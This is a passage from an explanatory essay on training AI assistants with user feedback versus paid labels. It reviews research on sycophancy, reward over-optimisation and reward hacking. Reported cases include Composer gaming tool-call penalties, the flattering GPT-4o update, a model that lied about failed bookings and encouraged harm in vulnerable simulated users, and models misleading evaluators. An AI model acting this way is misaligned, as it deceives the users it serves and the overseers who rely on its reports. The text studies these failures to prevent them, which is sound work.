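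*Who's in Charge?* reports similar cases from an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude in December 2025. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. Such cases were rare. Signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users gave higher than average ratings to conversations in which Claude could distort their beliefs, and to those in which they handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. Ratings were also above average where users had visibly come to believe something false. They were well below average where users had acted or made judgements against their own values, and many of those users had already expressed regret. Ratings seem to reflect users' considered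 preferences only once users have noticed that something went wrong.

This is a correlation, and each rating covers a whole conversation. Nobody rated what a more careful assistant would have said, so we can't conclude that users would have preferred the riskier answer to a better one. Anthropic's preference model, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, showed a weaker tendency. When researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to tempt the assistant, the share of answers that took over the user's judgement did not change much.

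Paid labels also record approval, but it is the annotator's rather than the user's. When an angry user asks for help replying to their partner, an annotator who reads the drafted reply isn't angry, so their view may be closer to what the user will think in the morning. But the annotator doesn't know the couple. Annotators are therefore probably a better guide than the user's immediate approval where most people would agree once they had calmed down, and a worse one where the right answer depends on who is asking.

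### When longer sessions leave users worse off

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how behaviour can mislead even a company that only wants to make its users happy. The paper compares such a company to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping the host would take the bowl away.

In their model, a person looking through a feed of posts or videos has a reflective self, whose preferences count as the real ones, and an impulsive self. The reflective self gets an average value of $v$ from each item, and the time spent on an item would be worth $W$ elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self wants to continue with probability $q$, so it wants $1/(1-q)$ items on average.

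The impulsive self acts faster. After each item, with probability $p$, it moves straight on to the next one without giving the reflective self a say. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's "moreishness". When the reflective self has had enough, the person still can't stop until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This adds $p/(1-p)$ items on average, each of which costs $W$ and gives nothing back. The expected session length $T$ and net benefit $S$ are therefore

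$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The reflective self can foresee all this and stays away from the platform if $S$ would be negative. Let $W$ be 1 and $v$ be 1.5.

| Content | $p$ | $q$ | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
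| As moreish as users will accept | 0.833 | 0.9 | 15 | 0 |
| More moreish still | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.929 | 14 | 7 |

If a platform's sessions grow from 10 items to 14, their length alone doesn't show whether the benefit to users has risen to 7 or fallen to 1. As the platform makes its content more moreish (harder to stop consuming), sessions get longer until users suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, sessions are longest at the point where users get no benefit.

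Moreish content isn't always bad, because it may also be more valuable. Suppose $v$ rises with moreishness, so that $v = 1.5 + 0.4p$. The benefit then climbs from 5 at $p = 0$ to 6 at $p = 0.5$, before falling to 4.2 at $p = 0.8$. Session length grows throughout, so it is a good guide to the benefit only while the benefit is also rising.

This may be why longer conversations on Chai predicted retention poorly. The reflective self decides whether to come back, so return visits should be better evidence of considered preference than session length is. They are still a coarse measure, because in the table a user who gets a benefit of 1 is as certain to return as one who gets 7.

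Chatbot users have to type something to continue, which gives them more chance than feed users to consider whether they want to. An assistant can weaken that protection by ending every answer with an enticing offer that users can accept by typing "yes".

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Researchers could directly compare behaviour with stated preference on Twitter (now X). Its main timeline ranked tweets by predicting what each user would do, such as reply, retweet or linger. Users could instead choose a timeline of the latest tweets from accounts they followed. In its own randomised experiments, Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline.

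In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets from both timelines for each of 806 users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). The users saw these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

Users liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the political tweets in the other timeline, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked political tweets were much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and the ranked timeline as a whole left users feeling worse about their political opponents.

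So engagement was generally a fair guide to what users valued, but it was misleading for one kind of content. A developer who checked only the average would have concluded that users were happy with the ranking.

Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement ranking, mostly because it dropped tweets by the user's political opponents and tweets attacking the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as in the engagement ranking. People can sincerely want something that is bad for public debate, so a better record of what each user wants doesn't settle what a platform should show.

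Milli and colleagues had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, and the engagement-based algorithm had selected half of them, so there may have been few civil tweets from political opponents. When they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, attacks on opponents became much rarer and the timeline no longer leaned further towards the user's own side. Their participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

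*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) tested recommendation systems fitted to either people's actual preferences or their ideal ones. It measured how 6,488 people responded, which the audit didn't do for its new timeline. The recommendations based on ideals got somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off, thought their time better spent and were willing to pay more. A company that judged the two systems by clicks could therefore have chosen the one that earned it less. The measures of wellbeing are self-reports, though, and people may feel obliged to say that getting what they aspire to did them good.

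### The case for trusting behaviour

Stated preferences can be idealised. People may tell a survey that they want long articles about foreign policy and then never open one. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) warns against replacing behaviour with stated preferences, because people often can't explain what they like. They know which plate of nachos is better without knowing how they decided. The paper recommends combining signals, including self-reports, search queries and how fast people interact.

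This objection is weaker against preference labels than against surveys, because annotators only have to say which answer is better, and people can report that much. The objection is stronger against annotators' written reasons and against guidelines in which a developer tries to spell out in advance what makes an answer good.

The stronger argument for relying on behaviour is that users often give something up when they act, while a careless survey answer has no consequences for the person who gives it. A customer who renews a subscription gives up money, and a programmer who keeps a suggested edit has to deal with its bugs. The strength of this argument depends on when users make the sacrifice and whether they notice it. Each extra post in a feed takes a few seconds, which users spend on impulse, whereas a renewal makes them stop and decide. Purchases, renewals and code that a programmer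 keeps are therefore better evidence than clicks or time spent.

Even what users pay for can be a misleading sign of what they value. *Who's in Charge?* describes users who consulted Claude before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first, and who became distressed at the thought of losing access. Such users would probably renew their subscriptions, and a company that measured satisfaction by retention would count them among its most satisfied users.

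Kleinberg and colleagues also assume in their model that the reflective self is right. But someone who plans to read history every evening and watches comedy instead may be tired, and the plan may have been a mistake. If so, what they do is a better guide to what is good for them than what they would say they prefer.

Users may also act to influence what the product shows them next. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) finds that behaviour reflects people's beliefs about the algorithm as well as their interests. A user might skip a video they would enjoy because they don't want to be shown similar ones for a week. The skip is then closer to a considered preference than to an impulse, but a developer who assumes the user disliked the video will be wrong.

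Praise can be strategic as well. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that some users praised a model after getting it to break its own rules, to encourage it to keep performing harmful tasks. A developer who rewarded every answer that drew praise would also reward the rule-breaking answers.

### What neither source records well

Both sources can miss harm that appears late. Annotators judge an answer within minutes or hours, and most business signals arrive within days. The harm from bad pension advice may not appear for decades, when nobody is likely to connect it to a conversation. Even a user who soon regrets taking advice may not go back to tell the assistant, so *Who's in Charge?* treats its counts of harm as a probable lower bound.

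People can't complain about a mistake they haven't noticed. Most users who adopted false beliefs in conversations with Claude kept believing them, and some ended relationships or lost money as a result. Hired judges can check facts, but they miss things too. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports that annotators tend to skip the later part of an answer, especially an answer they go on to reject. Don-Yehiya and colleagues considered having people compare the revised answers but dropped the idea because the answers were long, the differences were small and the topics required too many kinds of expertise. An annotator could easily miss that a command lacks a condition and would delete every account. A user who ran the command would find out, but many errors don't have such obvious effects.

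**Effects on other people.** A partner who receives an AI-drafted message can't rate it. In the conversations where Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, the most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling, and that person wasn't there to object. Paid annotators have an advantage over signals that come only from the user, because a developer can tell them to consider third parties. But they still see only the text, so they have to imagine how those people are affected.

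Users' reactions don't include those of people who left or never came. Suppose a coding assistant has 500 expert users and 500 beginners. Its terse answers satisfy 80% of the experts and 30% of the beginners, so 55% of users are satisfied. Then half of the dissatisfied users leave. The assistant now has 450 experts and 325 beginners, and 71% of its users are satisfied, although its answers haven't changed. If the developer retrains the assistant on these users' reactions, experts will supply a larger share of the feedback than before, the answers may become terser, and more beginners may leave.

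Paid labels can also leave out the preferences of people who don't use the product. If the developer takes its prompts from current users, annotators will judge answers to those users' questions. To learn what other people want, the developer has to contact former users or recruit people who have never tried the product, and ask them for their own questions.

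## What happens when a model is trained hard on each source

Feedback can predict quality well and still fail as a training target. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, whether the high score comes from the answer's quality or from an error in the reward.

Suppose an answer's score is its true value plus an error, $S = V + E$. Let $V$ and $E$ be independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between score and value is then 0.71, and the expected value of an answer with score $s$ is

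$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}\,s = \frac{s}{2}$$

If the policy writes 100 answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, that answer's score averages 3.5 but its actual value averages 1.8, so half of the apparent gain is error. Choosing from more answers still improves the result.

That changes if the reward badly overrates a few answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that raises its score by 10 points without raising its value. The correlation between score and value drops only from 0.71 to 0.69, so a developer who checks the reward on a sample of ordinary answers will probably miss the trick.

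| Answers to choose from | Score, no trick | Value, no trick | Score, with the trick | Value, with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 1.0 |

With 1,000 answers, at least one contains the trick 63% of the time, and an answer with the trick then almost always scores highest, whatever its value. The last two rows show over-optimisation, as the score doubles while the value falls by more than a third.

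Reinforcement learning can do more damage, because it can spread a trick from one answer in 1,000 to most of them, as began to happen with "bye" in Meta's chatbot. The trick may also make answers worse. If each step towards telling users what they want to hear adds 1 point of error to the score but takes 0.4 points of value from the answer, the score rises by 0.6 per step. After five steps, the score has risen by 3 points even though the answers' value has fallen by 2.

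The policy can also affect which of its failures get recorded. Cursor's engineers used to discard training examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples carried no penalty. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

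### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

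According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's account doesn't include an experiment that removes one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs reward contributed.

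The A/B test before the release measured thumbs ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and usage. The results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But if users give flattery a thumbs up, a model trained on those ratings will also do well in a test that counts them, because the test has the same error as the reward.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy either. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision.

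In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a later statement, it promised to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some versions early, and block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. It did not promise in either statement to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and in the later one it still called them a useful signal.

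### Simulated users

GPT-4o's flattery was obvious within days, partly because so many people encountered it. In an early demonstration, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined whether training on user feedback could cause harm that most users would never see.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on feedback from language models playing users. In each round, Llama talked to these simulated users, and training made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The researchers chose four settings where they expected trouble.

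| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the policy learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting a harmful urge | Encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not mentioning the failure | Say that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | The user tries it and has a good experience | Leave out the dangers |
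| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even the most extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. At first, every simulated user rewarded them, which the researchers considered unrealistic for therapy, so they then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible and gave those users background descriptions suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The policy learned to encourage harmful urges in those users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This gets the highest possible reward because each group receives answers it rates well. The result held even when the descriptions did not say that the susceptible users were gullible.

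Standard tests didn't detect the problem. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model's scores for sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training. Mixing in safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer users away from making them.

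The simulation can't show how many real users would reward such answers, because language models played the users and the researchers' instructions largely determined what those models approved of. The researchers call the advice setting unrealistic and acknowledge that they ran no tests with real users. Their result on targeting therefore shows only that training can find and exploit a small group of users if they reward harmful answers and the policy can recognise them.

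Later work has found similar effects with other simulated audiences. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between two versions of each text, and the researchers trained the models on the winners. They used two training methods and five measures of bad behaviour, such as false claims about a product. Bad behaviour rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons. In the other two, disinformation fell in one model's social media posts.

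Many of the increases were small in absolute terms. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but in the detailed results these figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% rise was an increase in the share of misleading pitches from 2.28% to 2.60%. Real people preferred pitches from the model trained with that method to the untrained model's in 56% of 925 comparisons, so the gain in appeal was not limited to the simulation. The models were given information about the product but not the audience, so this experiment couldn't test targeting.

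*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger effect when training rewarded a shopping assistant for the shopper's immediate satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about whether a product had the feature a shopper wanted, it claimed the product had it 21% of the time before training and 85% afterwards. When its information showed the feature was missing, the rate rose from 12% to 68%. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. Training mostly weakened the link between those beliefs and the assistant's claims, and did less to make the beliefs themselves wrong.

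### How hard developers can train on paid labels

Researchers have measured over-optimisation most carefully on preference labels. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model so that they could check every answer. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimised policies against the smaller models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that over-optimisation persisted in their experiments, though larger reward models and more labels reduced it.

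Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much training a given number of labels can support. In their theory, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ answers and contains no information about the rest. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those $2M$, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly. The distance that the policy moves from its starting point, $K$, measured as a KL divergence, sets a second limit. Together they give

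$$\text{real gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the probability that an answer is relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, further training can't raise this limit and risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Ten times as many labels raise the useful $K$ by only about 2.3. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 10,000 labels to 100,000 increases it by 12%.

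The experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best real gain followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ with an $R^2$ of 0.95 to 0.99, although $\log M$ fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that flipped about a third of the labels.

These experiments tested noise but not bias, because all the labels came from the same gold reward that the researchers used to measure success, and the flips didn't consistently favour one kind of answer. The result therefore seems to favour business signals only where their errors are random. In that case, a company with millions of records can train a model harder before the errors outweigh the gains.

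New labels on the latest policy's answers also help. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used a gold reward model to supply new labels in each of four rounds. Over-optimisation shrank but never disappeared, and most methods gained little after the third round. Keeping the labels from every earlier round worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was safer than continuing from a later version, because policies that continued often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Jackson and colleagues release Composer so often for a similar reason, warning that training on reactions to an older version makes over-optimisation more likely.

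Developers can't avoid over-optimisation by doing without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports it in DPO and in systems that only choose among finished answers.

### How a mild preference for agreement grows

Paid labels can teach a model sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that annotators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, even after accounting for truthfulness. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how training amplifies such a preference.

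Suppose a user states a false belief, and the policy agrees with it 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time. Annotators choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time, so the reward model scores it 0.5 points higher. If all agreeing answers have the same score and all correcting answers have the same score, the best policy under the usual objective satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(\text{agree})}{\pi(\text{correct})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{agree})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct})}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

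where $\Delta$ is the gap of 0.5 and $\beta$ is the strength of the leash on the policy. When $\beta$ is 1, the policy agrees 29% of the time. At 0.25 it agrees 65% of the time, and at 0.1 it agrees 97% of the time. The annotators' preference hasn't changed, but the policy now almost always endorses the mistake.

Shapira and colleagues measured how common such gaps are, using factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the others, so training on labels can also teach a model to correct people.

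These results are consistent with Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding that people were indifferent to flattery aimed at someone else. An annotator may be unmoved by praise for a stranger and still prefer an answer that repeats a misconception they share. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that labels favor sycophantic answers more when the person judging the answers also wrote the prompt. They didn't test this, but if they are right, business signals are especially likely to favor sycophancy, because the user who reacts to an answer normally wrote the prompt.

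Having several annotators judge each pair would not help much either, because people who work under the same conditions can share a bias, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out.

### Can training teach a model to fool paid evaluators?

Paid evaluators can miss errors, so training might reward a model for hiding them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported evidence of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program. After reinforcement learning, they approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's outputs, but the outputs were barely more accurate. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one reading experiment, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 points.

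That evidence is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim, though they did not repeat the tests with people. They say in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that the risk is plausible but the reported effects are probably much too large. Carroll also co-led the study of simulated users, so at least one of the critics takes the general danger seriously.

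### Who is influenced, and who notices

Williams and colleagues argue that a model can exploit users more easily than paid annotators. The model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. It can learn about a user from the conversation and sometimes from a memory of earlier ones. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. Annotators who write the prompts themselves are somewhat easier to exploit, because their prompts give the model information about them.

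Users can also influence the model on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users could make a model give false information. This is harder to control than bad work from paid annotators, whom a vendor can check and dismiss, because almost anyone can open an account and give feedback.

How soon users notice the harm depends on the task. Jackson and colleagues say that each attempt at reward hacking in Cursor becomes a bug report, because programmers soon notice bad code. A buyer may discover a false claim about a product when the product arrives, but a user may never discover that an assistant has confirmed a false belief.

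If an annotator approves a wrong answer, the developer can have an expert with more time check it, ideally before release. A wrong answer that a user approves looks like a success, so the developer has no obvious reason to check it. Random checks can easily miss harmful answers when only 2% of users receive them. A reviewer who reads 50 conversations, each from a different user, has a 36% chance of seeing none from the affected users.

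### Limiting the weight

The simplest remedy is to give user feedback little weight, but the right weight depends on the other rewards. In the earlier example of a user with a false belief, suppose user feedback favours agreement by 0.5 points and the primary reward favours correction by 0.2. With a weight of 0.3 on user feedback, agreement gains 0.15 points and loses 0.2, so training makes it rarer. If another change cuts the primary reward's margin to 0.1, agreement scores 0.05 points higher than correction. With a weak penalty for departing from the starting model ($\beta = 0.01$), the share of answers that agree rises from less than 1% to 97%, although the weight on user feedback hasn't changed.

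OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update describes something similar but gives no figures for the size of each effect. Testing each change separately isn't enough, so a developer should recheck a reward's weight whenever it changes another reward or lets training move the model further from its starting point.

### Requiring a minimum quality

A developer can also count user feedback only when an answer passes a quality check, as Han and colleagues proposed for hearts. But the policy can then learn whatever the check misses, as it did in the booking experiment. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues found that a policy trained only on borderline conversations that passed the filter could still become consistently harmful.

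Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example with a gap of 0.5 points, a penalty of 0.5 would keep agreement at its original 20%. They prove that this correction changes the trained policy as little as possible while preventing sycophancy from increasing. But it requires a reliable detector of agreement, and they warn that a policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors. They haven't yet tested it in training.

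### Waiting for the outcome

Delayed feedback has stronger experimental support. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a language model played a shopper and judged a shopping assistant. The researchers trained one version of the assistant on judgements made right after the conversation, and another on judgements made after the simulated shopper had learned whether the purchase met its needs. They tested both versions with 200 people.

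| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants would have looked about equally good in an A/B test that stopped at the first rating. A real shop could wait to see whether customers return their purchases. The researchers simulated the outcome instead of waiting, but that requires a model that predicts outcomes well enough.

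The method works best when people can see the mistake from the outcome. In this test, they learned whether a product had a particular feature, such as an 8K screen. Few outcomes are that clear, and some, such as a renewed subscription, can reflect dependence rather than considered preference. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training on long-term rewards improve, but in their own trials with conversations of up to ten steps, training was too unstable to test this properly.

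### Letting testers block a release

Expert testers can catch problems that a reward and an A/B test both miss. Before the GPT-4o update, they were the only part of OpenAI's review that raised a relevant doubt, and the company overruled them. If testers had a veto, even a vague objection would be enough to delay a release while someone investigated. This would sometimes delay a good model, but an unnecessary delay of a few days does little harm compared with a faulty release to the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week.

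A veto would do less against targeted behaviour, because a sceptical expert is unlikely to see the answers a model gives a dependent user. Testers would have to pose as dependent users. Williams and colleagues also recommend carefully inspecting suspicious answers to the training prompts, since general tests may not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Normally only the developer can do this, because outsiders don't have those prompts.

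## Using a few paid labels where business signals fail

A customer-service assistant answers thousands of questions a day about deliveries and lost passwords. If one way of explaining a password reset leaves more customers stuck, the developer will soon see more of them asking again, so paid comparisons of the explanations would add little. But records of repeat questions are nearly useless for judging how the assistant handles someone who wants to get into another person's account, because few people ask for this and a harmful answer would please those who do.

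A developer can rely on free feedback for common requests and buy labels for cases where that feedback is missing or a mistake would be dangerous. Labels can also resolve conflicting signals, as when a customer thanks the assistant on Monday and asks the same question again on Wednesday. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a similar division in an e-commerce company's annotation work. The system estimates whether a quick model answer will do or the model needs to reason at length, and sends an item to a person when neither looks reliable.

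Signals can also correct labels. At Airbnb, Zhao and colleagues trained a model on the answers that support staff preferred. Its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its citation accuracy score fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When the researchers also took into account whether staff had adopted the answer, the citation score rose to 0.137 and helpfulness was 0.718, still above the original 0.694.

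### How RLTHF finds the labels worth checking

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to label a whole dataset cheaply, then has people correct the labels most likely to be wrong. GPT-4o reads a description of the task and picks the better answer in each pair.

The researchers train a reward model on these labels and use it to score the same pairs. For each pair, they subtract the score of the answer GPT-4o rejected from that of the answer it chose. A large positive gap means the label fits the patterns the reward model has learned. A small or negative gap means the pair is hard to judge or GPT-4o mislabeled it.

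RLTHF then sorts the pairs from the largest gap to the smallest and plots the gaps as a curve with two sharp bends. Most labels before the first bend are right, while many after the second are wrong. At the far end, the reward model's scores contradict the labels as strongly as they support those at the first bend, and RLTHF reverses these labels without human review. People start checking pairs from the edge of that region.

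The next reward model learns from the checked pairs and from AI-labelled pairs that lie well before the second bend. Each checked pair counts four times so that the far more numerous AI labels don't outweigh the checked ones. The researchers sort the pairs again with the new reward model, and people check another batch. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

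RLTHF needed human labels for only 6% of HH-RLHF, a set of about 161,000 pairs of chatbot answers, and 7% of TL;DR, which has about 93,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. At $5 a label, labeling HH-RLHF would cost about $48,000 instead of $805,000. In the table, the win rate is how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the trained policy's answers to those of the same model before preference training.

| | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
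|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with GPT-4o's labels alone | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy after RLTHF | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Win rate, GPT-4o's labels alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate, same number of human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Win rate, RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Win rate, human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing the right pairs for people to check wasn't enough on its own. In a test that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, the researchers neither repeated the checked pairs nor left out doubtful AI labels. After five rounds of human corrections, accuracy on HH-RLHF had risen only from 75.0% to 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method, which did both.

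These savings are probably too optimistic, because the corrections came from the datasets' existing human labels, not from people checking pairs during the experiment. Xu and colleagues had first trained a reward model on those labels and reversed the ones that conflicted with its predictions, which changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They did this to remove annotators' mistakes, and policies trained on the changed labels did win more often. But the change also made the labels easier for a reward model to learn, which favours a method that uses a reward model to find errors. Corrections made by people would be noisier. At a flip rate of 18%, even a perfect reward model would match only 82% of single human labels.

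### Choosing a judge for each request

A developer can also decide who should judge a request before anyone labels it. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, do this with a group of reward models. The policy writes 20 answers to each prompt, and each reward model votes for the one it scores highest. The researchers measure disagreement by the entropy of the votes:

$$\mathrm{VE} = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

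where $p_j$ is the share of votes for answer $j$. If all the reward models choose the same answer, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two answers, it is 0.69. For each batch, AERO finds the cut-off that best separates prompts with high disagreement from the rest. It sends the high-disagreement prompts to an expensive judge and lets the reward models label the others, using the pair of answers they are surest about.

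AERO trains the reward models only on the expensive labels, since they would otherwise learn from their own predictions. It also drops pairs that the reward models score almost equally, on the grounds that the answers are too similar in quality for a label to be useful. This saves money but may discard requests where people's values differ.

In tests with two small policies and up to 30,000 expensive labels, policies trained with AERO beat their starting models more often than policies trained with three rival methods on the same number of labels. The expensive labels came from a reward model that was also used to determine which answers won, so these results don't show how well AERO works with human judges.

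AERO's cut-off doesn't limit how many wrong labels get through. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang et al., 2026) calibrates its cut-offs on randomly chosen items with known answers, which keeps the error rate below a chosen limit with high probability. With a 5% limit on a set of maths problems, this cut the cost of labelling by 78.5% compared with using experts for everything. A developer could calibrate cut-offs for preferences similarly, but would have to treat people's judgements as the known answers.

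Disagreement also can't reveal a mistake that all the reward models share. To catch such mistakes, *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) checks some confident labels too, choosing prompts that least resemble those the model has already labelled correctly. Its experiments covered reasoning tasks such as maths and physics.

### What would change with business signals

RLTHF and AERO took their cheap labels from AI, and both depend on wrong labels standing out, which errors in business signals may not do. If most customers thank the assistant for unhelpful flattery, both RLTHF and SelectiveRM would treat the few honest complaints as errors. RLTHF would also automatically reverse the most suspicious ones. A company using business signals should remove that automatic step and have people check some of the records that look most reliable.

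A developer can also get an AI label for any answer, including one that no user has seen. Business signals exist only for answers that users have received, so a company can't find dangerous requests that nobody has sent yet by looking for suspicious records, and still has to write or search for such requests separately.

The sorting would have to change as well, because customers usually react to one answer rather than comparing two. The company could compare each reaction with the reward model's prediction. For example, a complaint would look suspicious if the model had predicted a 95% chance that the answer would please the customer.

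### How many labels a signal can save

Even a biased signal can help a company measure its assistant's average quality. Suppose the company pays people to judge a random sample of answers, and they rate 64% as good. In that sample, 40% of answers have a positive signal, such as a thank-you, compared with only 36% across all conversations. The sample happens to include too many satisfied customers, so the true share of good answers is probably a little below 64%.

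The company can correct for this with a *control variate*, a cheap measurement whose overall average it already knows:

$$\hat\mu = \bar H_n - \lambda\big(\bar S_n - \bar S_{\text{all}}\big)$$

Here $\bar H_n$ is the average label in a sample of $n$ answers, $\bar S_n$ is the average signal in that sample, and $\bar S_{\text{all}}$ is the average signal over all conversations. $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the estimate becomes $64 - 0.5 \times 4 = 62\%$. Averaged over many random samples, $\bar S_n$ equals $\bar S_{\text{all}}$, so the correction averages zero and adds no bias, whatever the signal measures. When the signal is a model's predictions, this method is called *prediction-powered inference*.

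If signals are plentiful, $\bar S_{\text{all}}$ is almost exact and the variance of the estimate is

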